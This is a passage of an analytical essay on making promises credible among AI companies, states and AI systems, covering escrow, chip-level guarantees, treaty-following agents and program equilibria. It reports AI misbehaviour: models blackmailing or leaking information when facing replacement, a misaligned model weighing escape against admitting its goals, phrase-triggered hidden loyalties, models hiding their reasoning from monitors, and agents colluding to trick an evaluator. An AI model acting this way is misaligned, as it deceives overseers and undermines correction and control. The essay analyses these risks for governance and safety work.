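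An evaluator's report can still help others act by giving trustees, employees and attorneys general the same evidence at the same time. Similarly, two groups of citizens can learn from a court's ruling that the ruler has wronged one of them. The report restrains the company only if one of its recipients has the power to respond and is willing to use it.

### Promises to AI systems

Some researchers want companies to be able to make binding promises to their own AI systems. A company might promise to reward a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) for admitting its real goals or for working honestly. Once the system has done this, the company has little reason to give the reward, like the government in Perino's model after a firm has developed the new technology. The system cannot sue because it is not a legal person.

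Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggests that an AI company sign an ordinary contract with several trustworthy people, who promise the model that they will use the money from the contract as it would wish. These people can sue the company, so the model has to trust only them. In a related scheme, a foundation's trustees would have a legal duty to represent the interests of AI systems.

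Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of escaping human control, and values success at 100 and failure at 0. Trying to escape is then worth 20 to it. If admitting its goals is worth 5 without a reward, and the promised reward is worth an additional 30, the model gains more by admitting them if it thinks its chance of receiving the reward is above one half, because 5 + 30 × ½ = 20. A legal contract could raise its estimate above that point. If the model had a 90 per cent chance of escaping, trying would be worth 90, and admitting its goals would be worth only 35 even if the reward were certain. Nardo accepts this limit and intends the scheme only for models that could not expect to overpower humanity.

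Readers of the proposal raised several other difficulties:

- The company controls almost everything a model sees, so it could fake the contract. A model free to browse the internet and hold video calls could check more easily, but people would find it harder to monitor.
- Courts consist of humans applying human law, and a model may doubt that they would rule against a human on its behalf.
- A model that is good at manipulation might use such deals to extract money or influence. One reader suggested paying only after the most dangerous period of AI development is over, which asks the model to trust people for longer.
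- The intermediaries might keep the money. An independent agent could hold it instead, but the company would then have to pay in advance.

Nardo came to think that most of the credibility would come from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and that the legal arrangements would add little. If so, the model relies on those people's character, which is the same gamble Frazier sees in Anthropic's trust.

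### What an override would cost

Of the AI companies' commitments, OpenAI's undertakings to the two attorneys general are the most clearly hard to override. OpenAI cannot cancel them on its own, it could be taken to court for breaching them, and it has already given up one plan to escape the nonprofit's control. The undertakings make it hard to abolish the foundation's powers, but it would be much easier to appoint foundation directors who will never use those powers.

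Anthropic's trust is better protected from financial temptation than from the company's insiders. The founders would find it hard to override the trust if employees refused to join them, but it could be easy if employees sided with them, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman. Meta would face consequences for defying a ruling on a single post, because it would be breaking a public promise, but it faced few when it changed the rules. Anthropic needed only a vote of its own board to revise its scaling policy, and it faced some criticism for doing so.

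None of these bodies is known to have stopped a company from releasing a model it wanted to release. It is also unknown whether the engineers, investors and customers a company depends on would support the first body to try.

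## Could a state with overwhelmingly powerful AI give up the power to break its word?

AI companies depend on staff, courts and customers who can punish them for breaking a promise. A state whose AI made it far stronger than every other state might not depend on anyone outside its borders. Suppose other governments expect the United States to gain such superiority within a few years. It promises now to leave them alone, but they know they won't be able to hold it to that promise later, so they may attack while they still can.

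In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could reassure its rivals. They consider a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability of a country to get its way in every sphere indefinitely. They call the worst use of this advantage "trampling", a threat to another country's survival. Under a strategy of restraint, the United States would convince its rivals that it would not trample them even if it easily could. It would do this in its own interest, to avoid a ruinous war, much as the leader in Myerson's model accepts a council that can depose him.

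Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, explains the danger using the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 theory. If a strong country has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, the weak one can hand over 80 per cent of what they would fight over, and both avoid the cost of fighting. The deal fails if the strong country can come back later for the rest. Other countries usually discourage this by cutting trade or military ties with a country that breaks a treaty, but a country with a decisive advantage could ignore them.

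### How penalties lose their force

Suppose the rival would lose 20 by going to war now and 100 by being trampled later. In Patell and Guest's model, it then holds back from war only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is 20 per cent or less.

One obstacle is the "power shift problem". A penalty that would deter the United States today may not deter it once it has powerful AI. For example, a loss of $1 trillion is about 3 per cent of a year's output for a $30 trillion economy, but only 0.3 per cent for one ten times as large. Foreign retaliation would also do relatively less damage as the US economy outgrew those of its trading partners.

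The other obstacle, the type shift problem, is that leaders and their aims change. Suppose each four-year presidential term brings a 10 per cent chance that a restrained government gives way to one that would trample its rivals. If the decisive advantage arrives after two terms, the cumulative chance is 19 per cent and the rival holds back. If it arrives after three, the chance is 27 per cent and the rival attacks. Leaders who stay in office may also become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held so much power, so a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how an official would use it.

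### Four kinds of costly signal

A government can make its word more credible by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, which sorts these costs by when the government incurs them and whether its later conduct affects them.

| Signal | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
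| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps its word | A deposit |

Suppose the United States would also lose 20 from a war, and an aggressive government would gain 50 from trampling its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. A restrained government will accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive government will accept up to 70, because it avoids the war and also gets to trample its rival later. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one too, so the rival can't learn from it which kind of government it faces. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

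Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they reduce what the government gains by breaking its promise. If it would lose 50 or more by doing so, even an aggressive government does better to keep its word, much as a high enough override cost protects a central bank. Both kinds of government make the promise, so the rival still cannot tell which kind it faces, but it can rely on the promise either way. A penalty this large also gives new leaders reason to keep the promise, unless they want to trample the rival more than anyone had foreseen.

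A penalty of that size is hard to find. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seems to gain from it. Other states may no longer be able to punish anyone. Patell and Guest think breaking the promise would still have some downside, because a country that could prosper peacefully might not want to rule the world as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough.

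### Limits inside the government

Congress could act as an enforcer if the president needed its approval for a first strike, an attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation. Presidents sometimes order limited attacks without asking Congress first. Under the War Powers Resolution, they must report within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days, but government lawyers argued that the 2011 air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities".

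New wording might not close such gaps. A 2014 bill would have covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, but an attack by AI weapons could be over in hours and involve no soldiers. A president could also order such an attack as a covert action and, in "extraordinary circumstances", tell only eight members of Congress.

Other measures include appointing officials with a record of moderation, opening secret weapons programmes to more oversight, and training government AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. Patell and Guest think that any one of these measures would probably be too weak to reassure a rival, but that several together might. They also warn that new rules for AI-designed weapons could alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons are close.

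### Putting assets in escrow

A state could place something valuable in escrow with a third party and forfeit it if it broke its promise. This is a reducible cost, which the parties can in principle make as large as they like. The third party is the enforcer, and it needs no new technology to hold money or property.

The parties must agree when the state gets its assets back. If they set a date, the state can wait and attack the day after. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips as the assets, which the state could keep in a foreign country indefinitely while running them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Another option is to return the assets a fixed number of years after the state's AI reaches an agreed level. This protects rivals for a limited time, which they could use to catch up or negotiate a new international order.

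The amount to put in escrow is harder to settle. Suppose the United States would gain 100 by breaking its promise today, and that this gain doubles every year as its AI improves. It puts 300 in escrow, and the money earns 5 per cent a year.

| Year | Gain from breaking the promise | Value of the escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 200 | 315 |
| 2 | 400 | 331 |
| 3 | 800 | 347 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 365 |

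At the start, the deposit in escrow is three times what the United States would gain by breaking its word, but by year 2 the gain is larger than the deposit. A deposit of 900 would delay this only until year 4. The rival can work this out in advance, so a fixed deposit may only postpone its attack.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could add to the deposit as its economy grows. But each payment would have to cover what the United States expects to gain from breaking its promise before the next payment is due. If payments are yearly and the gain doubles every year, the deposit must always be at least twice the current gain, or the United States will be better off breaking its promise than making the next payment. Patell and Guest also mention prized historical artefacts, which powerful AI would not make more plentiful, but it is hard to imagine a collection worth as much as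 world dominance.

The state could also override the escrow by force, using the same weapons it turns on its rival. The custodian might destroy the assets as soon as it saw the attack begin, so the state would have to strike the custodian and the rival at the same time. Bribes and threats might be easier, since a small host country could give way like the outsider in Schelling's house-buying example.

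The United States could instead keep its data centres at home and leave them open to attack, an option Karl Mueller considers in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). This would reassure rivals only if they believed they could do enough damage to deter the United States from breaking its word. That would be hard to arrange because the American AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies.

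### Weapons that can only respond to an attack

In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits on offensive use. In the strictest version, they can fire only after an enemy attacks. If all of a country's weapons worked this way, nobody in its government could order a first strike, whatever the gain. This would foreclose the option, so the growth that defeats an escrow would not matter.

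Such a weapon has to detect an attack, but its owner might fake one to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. When the two sides negotiate the technical standard, each will favour conditions that it secretly knows how to fake. A limit on location is simpler, because a missile that shuts down when it enters another country's airspace only has to track its own position.

Nuclear weapons carry electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, but those locks restrain individual officers and leave the government free to fire. To restrain the government, engineers would have to invent locks that it could not remove from its own weapons. Rivals would also need to check that most of the arsenal had these locks and that no factory was making weapons without them.

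A purely defensive weapon can also help an attacker. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list advanced missile defence among technologies that would foreseeably undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. A country that could shoot down every incoming missile could attack with its ordinary weapons without fear of retaliation. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. The United States withdrew in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice.

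### Automatic penalties

A state could also arrange for its own assets to shut down or destroy themselves if it launched a first strike. Patell and Guest call this automatic degradation and give the example of a switch that cuts power to crucial military data centres. The mechanism replaces the escrow's custodian, so there is nobody to bribe.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a penalty of this kind. If any party reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned the following month, but Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The penalty was meant to be automatic, but it still needed governments willing to apply it. A physical mechanism, such as a switch in a data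 centre, is attractive because it would not need this.

But the switch would be on the territory of the state it is meant to punish, so that state's engineers could disconnect it or fool its sensors. The state could also build new AI systems without such a switch. Patell and Guest suggest that the mechanism could treat building them as a breach too, though it would then have to detect secret construction as well as attacks.

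False alarms are another danger, and an enemy might cause one by faking evidence of an American strike. Even without sabotage, a mechanism with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year has about an 18 per cent chance of at least one within 20 years. A cancel button would reduce this risk, but a state with overwhelming power might find a way to press it after actually carrying out an attack. Making the shutdown temporary would limit the damage from a mistake, but it would also weaken the penalty.

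### Chips that limit what their owner can compute

Limits on computing would take effect before a state had built the AI that gave it superiority. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a second processor to each AI chip to check what the chip is doing. A sealed enclosure would protect both and could disable the chip if anyone tried to break in. The second processor could enforce a rule, such as a cap on the computation used to train a model, or just produce proof of what the chip had done.

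In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every member of a small group of major states must digitally sign any change to the rules. Each set of rules expires after, say, three months, but a majority can extend it if the group cannot agree on a new one. This prevents any state from rewriting the rules or halting the whole system alone. The group could also give each bloc a veto by letting it withhold the licences that keep much of the others' AI hardware running. States that had fallen behind would rarely use the veto, but it would help them bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology.

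The enforcers here are the state's rivals, and they get their power while they are still strong enough to insist on it. The state could override them by making chips without the second processor. No country has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, so this would take time, and the rivals could respond.

A secret flaw would be much more dangerous. If one state found a way to free its own chips from the rules and then refused to sign any change, every other state would stay bound, and the system would have helped create the superiority it was meant to prevent. Aarne and Petrie think this risk might make binding rules unacceptable to important states. They lean towards chips that only provide proof, because the other states can then stop complying as soon as one cheats.

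They also argue that such agreements could last. Suppose a state values the present balance of power at 1, winning the AI race at 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If breaking the agreement first gives the state a 75 per cent chance of winning, a breach is worth 1.125, which is more than the present balance. A 12 per cent risk that the race ends in catastrophe lowers that value to 0.99, so the state keeps its word. But if the state were certain to win, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed one in three to deter it. The agreement is therefore most fragile when one state is sure of winning, which is the situation that Patell and Guest worry about.

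Much of this hardware does not exist yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) assesses 20 proposed mechanisms and finds that chips with built-in off-switches, and chips that count their own computation in a way the owner can't falsify, still need research. Ansari rates joint approval of training runs by several governments as speculative. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip counting would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that the chips would take another 4 years to spread. That would be too late for a state that gained superiority sooner. Ansari also expects many governments to refuse any arrangement that lets foreigners switch off their chips.

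Limits on chips also do not cover everything AI produces. A model that stays within the rules might still help scientists design a new weapon, and the weapon would work without the model. A rule strict enough to prevent this could also block much useful research.

### Rivals who are unsure

The discussion so far has assumed that the rival is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think restraint is much more practical if rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to trample them.

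Suppose a rival puts the first of these chances at 70 per cent and the other two at 60 per cent each. The chance of being trampled is then about 25 per cent, above the 20 per cent threshold in the earlier example, so the rival attacks. If the United States can reduce the last of the three from 60 to 40 per cent, the chance of being trampled falls to about 17 per cent and the rival holds back. Measures too weak to convince a fearful rival might be enough to do this. They also don't have to work forever if the rival expects to catch up.

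Informed people disagree widely about the first figure. Delaney thinks that the only country with superintelligence would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. A reader who had studied the question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent, because destroying every means of retaliation is so hard. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons or disconnect them from networks. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects progress to be gradual and uneven, so that no single advance gives one side control of everything.

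If they are right, rivals will still be able to punish a broken promise, and the United States can make its promise believable by more ordinary means. But Mueller points out that a rival acts on what it believes. A government that expects to be disarmed next year has the same reason to attack whether or not it is right.

### Avoiding superiority altogether

Some writers think no reassurance could be enough. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, and that an American promise to use it peacefully would not reassure Russia. It defends a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states should threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to achieving dominance, to deter one another from seeking it.

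Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Each side would also struggle to tell when the other's project had become dangerous enough to attack, so it might strike on poor evidence. He proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each keeps up technologically and makes its own society harder to disrupt.

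States that lag behind would rather have a guarantee that nobody gets too far ahead than a promise from the leader not to attack. Aarne and Petrie explain that a laggard that accepts the promise may later be hopelessly outmatched by unforeseen technologies and have little left to bargain with. It therefore does better to demand limits early. The leader prefers to make the promise, because limits would take away much of the benefit of its lead.

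*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to stop any country from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some existing models already exceed. Its inspectors would monitor every cluster of more than 16 advanced AI chips (16 chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025). The ban is mainly meant to prevent superintelligent AI from escaping human control, but it would also stop any one state from using such AI to gain superiority.

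Each country would then make its promise to others that could still punish a breach. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. The agreement is also meant to end once superintelligence can be built safely. The countries would then have to decide who may build it and what would stop the builder from using it against the others.

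## Could the enforcer be an AI system that nobody can override?

A state that had built superintelligent AI might have no rival left to punish it for breaking a promise, but it would still have to act through its AI systems. If those systems refused to help break the promise, the state would have to keep it.

An AI enforcer would have some advantages over a judge or a central banker. It need not age, retire or have a future career to protect. If someone destroys it, a copy can replace it. Before relying on it, people can test a copy on thousands of imaginary disputes, which nobody can do with a candidate for the Supreme Court. They may also be able to inspect how it works inside.

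### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

A leader who wants to seize power illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that AI agents could remove this check. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal and avoids breaking the law only when its principal might suffer for it.

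Human officials also face personal penalties. In one of the article's examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. Even if the law prevents the prisoner from suing the state, he can sue the warden for damages. An AI agent in the warden's place would have no money to lose.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require AI agents to refuse illegal orders, especially when the agents work for the government. Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. Current AI models can read statutes and court rulings directly, so they could in principle follow laws in general.

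Replacing many officials with copies of one model can make it less likely that somebody refuses. Suppose an illegal plan needs 20 officials, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. All 20 will go along only about 12 per cent of the time. Twenty copies of one model will tend to give the same answer, so if the model has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the plan goes ahead about 90 per cent of the time. Training might make a model refuse far more reliably than people do. But if it refuses 99 per cent of the time and the leader can reword the order 100 times, at least one version will get through about 63 per cent of the time, assuming the attempts are independent.

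Law-following agents also give little protection against a ruler who can change the law. Erdoğan used a decree to give himself sole power to appoint Turkey's central bank governor. Unless a higher law forbade the decree, a law-following agent would have applied it, perhaps more faithfully than human officials.

### AI agents that follow a treaty

A state cannot rewrite a treaty alone, so a treaty may be a firmer basis for a promise. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that states agree on a treaty and deploy AI agents that follow instructions except where doing so would break it.

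Before acting, an agent would check its task for anything the treaty might forbid and work out what the relevant clauses mean. If the text was unclear, it could consult a tribunal's rulings. It would then estimate the chance that the action would breach the treaty, and refuse if that chance was above a limit, which the treaty could set.

AI agents that follow a treaty could help with promises that a state will be tempted to break once it is far ahead, such as a promise to share the wealth that AI creates. If the state's agents already follow the treaty by then, Maas and Olasunkanmi think the promise could become "nearly irrevocable". Other states would also have less need to inspect the orders its officials give, because the agents would refuse orders that the treaty forbids.

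AI agents might interpret the treaty in ways that suit their own state, since AI models tend to give people the answers they want. An agent could even conclude that the treaty binds only states, not AI systems, so the text should name the agents it covers. If many agents share a task, each may judge its own part legal even though the whole task breaches the treaty.

Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest a tribunal of human judges whose interpretations the agents would follow. It could rule on hypothetical cases in advance and revise its rulings later, so the agents would not be permanently bound to one interpretation. A state that disliked the rulings might still withdraw from the treaty, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. If the treaty allows withdrawal after six months' notice, the agents can bind the state for only six months after it gives notice.

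### Programs that read each other

AI systems may also make promises to one another, perhaps while negotiating for companies or governments. They can bind themselves to these promises by handing over the choice they would otherwise make later.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why such an enforcer might help. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of 2.

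In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. If both submit a program that cooperates when the other program is identical and otherwise defects, both get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this one is fragile, because adding a harmless comment to one program's code makes the other defect.

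A more robust program searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate.

The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if we can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then we can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true, so the theorem implies that such a proof exists. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that no opponent can exploit this program,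 because it cooperates only when it has proof that the opponent will too.

They also study programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation. But a player must also be unable to swap its program after the other side has read it. Otherwise it could show a cooperative program and run one that defects.

### A mediator that plays for both sides

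Dov Monderer and Tennenholtz proposed a mediator that announces its plan in advance and acts for any player who chooses to delegate to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. The table shows what one player gets.

| Player's choice | Other player delegates | Other player defects | Other player cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
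| Delegate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better than both if the other player also delegates. Both players might still refuse the mediator if each expected the other to defect, because delegating alone gains nothing. According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that a mediator needs to know only who has delegated. They also showed that in symmetric games, where all players are in the same position, some mediator can always sustain the outcome with the highest total payoff.

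*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to get six language models to cooperate in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs. Without such mechanisms, the models consistently defected. Mediators, and contracts that attach payments to actions, were best at getting capable models to cooperate. Repeated play was much less effective when the models kept meeting new partners.

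The models evidently responded to the advantage of a mediator, but the mediator in the experiment always kept to its plan. Suppose a player can pretend to delegate and then secretly try to cancel the delegation. If it succeeds, it defects against a cooperating partner and gets 3. If the mediator notices, it defects on the partner's behalf and the cheat gets 1. With a chance q of success, cheating yields 3q + (1 − q) on average, which is more than the 2 from honest delegation if q is above one half. McCallum's objection to central bank contracts applies here too, because the players have to trust that nobody can cancel the delegation unseen.

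### What other AI systems could check

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways advanced AI systems might make their promises to one another believable, and finds potentially serious drawbacks in all of them. Reading a system's code to check its promises works for short programs, but developers train modern AI systems on huge amounts of data and cannot tell what the systems will do just by reading the code. AI systems might later redesign themselves to be easier to understand, in which case commitment would be hardest in the early years. Even then, a system could have started something before the redesign that would not be visible in its new design.

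Even if the appointed agent has different goals, as Rogoff's banker does, others must still be able to verify those goals. An arbiter that several parties build together might verify them, but it would need far more computing power than any of those parties. Simple automatic devices are easier to inspect, but they cannot encode complicated agreements and respond badly to events their designers did not foresee.

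An AI system's good record is also weak evidence that it will keep future promises if the stakes keep rising. A system that intends to break its largest promise has a strong reason to keep the smaller ones that come first, particularly if breaking the largest would leave nobody able to punish it.

Trust might also spread through intermediaries. If system A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have a long history, B can vouch for A and C to each other. Leskelä offers this only as a rough sketch and doubts it would apply to realistic situations. Promises to cooperate may be easier to verify than threats, because checking another system's intentions takes effort, and a system will make that effort to get a good deal but not to confirm that a threat against it is real.

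### Retraining, replacement and the off switch

A company that wants to change its AI model's behaviour can train the model further, without the hearings and lawsuits that have kept Lisa Cook in office, and perhaps without anyone outside the company noticing. If nobody notices, overriding the model may cost the company little more than the computing.

*Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which some leading models blackmailed people or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement by an updated version. Such resistance doesn't make a model a reliable enforcer, because a model that will blackmail people to stay in place may also break other rules, including the treaty it is there to enforce.

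The principal can also leave the enforcer alone and give its work to a newer model, much as Andrew Jackson let the Second Bank's charter run out. AI developers release new models every few months, so an AI enforcer could lose its position much sooner than the bank did.

A treaty could require the AI agents that help develop new models to ensure that every successor also follows the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that many states would accept this. The agents would need wide access to networks and authority over research, which would be dangerous if they were misaligned.

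Whoever controls the enforcer's computers can switch it off. Keeping copies in several countries would stop one government from deleting it, but that government could still disconnect it from the country's army and ministries. The copies abroad could still issue rulings, but nobody in that country would carry them out.

To keep anyone from overriding it, the enforcer would need to control the weapons, the power supply and the production of its own replacements. It would then be a new sovereign, as Hobbes said any judge able to punish the sovereign must be.

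### Hidden loyalties

A principal doesn't need to override an enforcer that is secretly loyal to it. A developer might train a model to apply a treaty faithfully until it sees a certain phrase, and to obey the developer from then on. If the phrase consists of four words from a list of 1,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a million random tests would have a one in a million chance of finding it. Inspecting the model's internals might work better, but only if the inspectors knew how to recognize such a loyalty.

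Giving an AI enforcer a hidden loyalty to one party resembles packing a court, except that the loyalty may leave no public sign. Such an enforcer is worse than none, because the other parties take fewer precautions when they trust it.

A rival state would therefore have to check several things:

- The model has no hidden loyalty. Inspectors could examine its training data and test it in a secure facility.
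- The model in use is the one they approved. They could compare its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how it behaves.
- The model goes on applying the treaty correctly. Another AI system could review a random sample of its decisions.
- The state has no other AI agents doing forbidden work in a hidden data centre or through a private company.

The last may be the hardest, although Maas and Olasunkanmi note that large data centres are difficult to hide. They also point out that some breaches are much easier to notice than others. A country will know at once if it stops receiving its promised share of AI's benefits, but it may never learn whose agents carried out a cyberattack against it. A secret project to automate AI research inside a government network could also run for a long time before anyone found out.

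### How well developers can shape and check a model

Developers can already shape models' behaviour a great deal by training them to follow long written descriptions of how to act, and the models often do so even in situations the descriptions don't cover. It is much harder to show that a model will keep following its description when the stakes are high or when it believes nobody is watching.

One common check is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this may not show how it reached the answer. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment in which the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding. The models correctly described how a lawyer should identify such rules, but further questioning showed that they had relied on a general search of the literature instead.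 Training can make this worse, because a model that developers penalise for bad reasoning may learn to hide the reasoning and still behave badly.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute found that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning as a way to check it. An AI enforcer is therefore becoming harder to inspect as it becomes more capable of the job.

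Using several AI systems to watch one another may not solve the problem, because they could collude. Duclaux and colleagues point to reports on the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents worked together to trick the evaluator, and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. If two AI monitors are each tempted to report the other, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means colluding. The transparency that helps AI systems keep agreements can therefore also help them collude against the people who rely on them.

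### An enforcer that nobody can correct

Suppose engineers overcame these obstacles and built an enforcer that nobody could retrain, replace or switch off. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve an institution's aims for millions of years, and perhaps far longer. Human institutions drift because their members die and later generations read the founding documents differently. AI systems could store the aims digitally, repair copying errors from backups and consult an original copy whenever a new question arose. Such an institution could last as long as no outside power could overthrow it.

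Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists institutions enforced by advanced AI among the developments that could have extremely long-lasting effects and are fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes, though its author is not very confident that these developments will occur.

An institution that lasts a million years will also preserve its founders' mistakes for that long. Leading AI companies therefore say they want models that people can correct. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally gives first priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. The reason it gives is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, also makes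 them subject to human oversight.

A model that follows these policies cannot be an enforcer that nobody can override, because it will not resist its developer's attempt to retrain it. But it could refuse an illegal order. The principal would then have to find engineers willing to retrain it and wait while they did so, and one of them might tell the public. Refusal can therefore make the model harder to override while leaving people able to fix it if it is faulty.

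Monetary policy involves a similar choice between credibility and flexibility. In the inflation example, an unbreakable rule of zero inflation does worse than Lohmann's banker, who gives way in deep slumps. If the shocks are large enough, the rule does worse than no commitment.

An AI enforcer's rule may also become outdated. Suppose a rule produces 10 units of benefit a year while it fits the circumstances and 30 units of harm a year once it does not, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that it permanently stops fitting. After five years, there is a 77 per cent chance that the rule still fits, and it produces about 1 unit of net benefit a year on average. After six years, the chance is 74 per cent and the average is slightly negative. After 20 years, the rule does about 16 units of net harm a year on average. A commitment that expired after five years would capture most of the benefit,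 while a permanent one would eventually do far more harm than good.

A principal who wants to break a promise can claim to be correcting a mistake, just as a government can blame inflation on a shock that nobody else can measure. A new law eventually replaces a bad monetary rule, but a mistake in a permanent AI enforcer might never be fixed. This is a strong reason to keep such a system correctable as long as nobody can verify what it will do.

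Keeping an AI enforcer correctable leaves power with whoever makes the corrections. The policies of Anthropic and OpenAI guard against a flawed model, but protect less against a company or government that retrains a sound model for its own ends. Requiring several parties with different interests to approve each change would help, as would a delay long enough for others to respond. Persson and Tabellini argued that a central bank's terms need to be hard to change only while existing wage contracts last. Many promises about AI could similarly be fixed for a limited time and then come up for renewal. But a promise not to attack a weaker country has to last as long as that country is weaker, so if its rival's lead is permanent, the promise can't safely have a renewal date.
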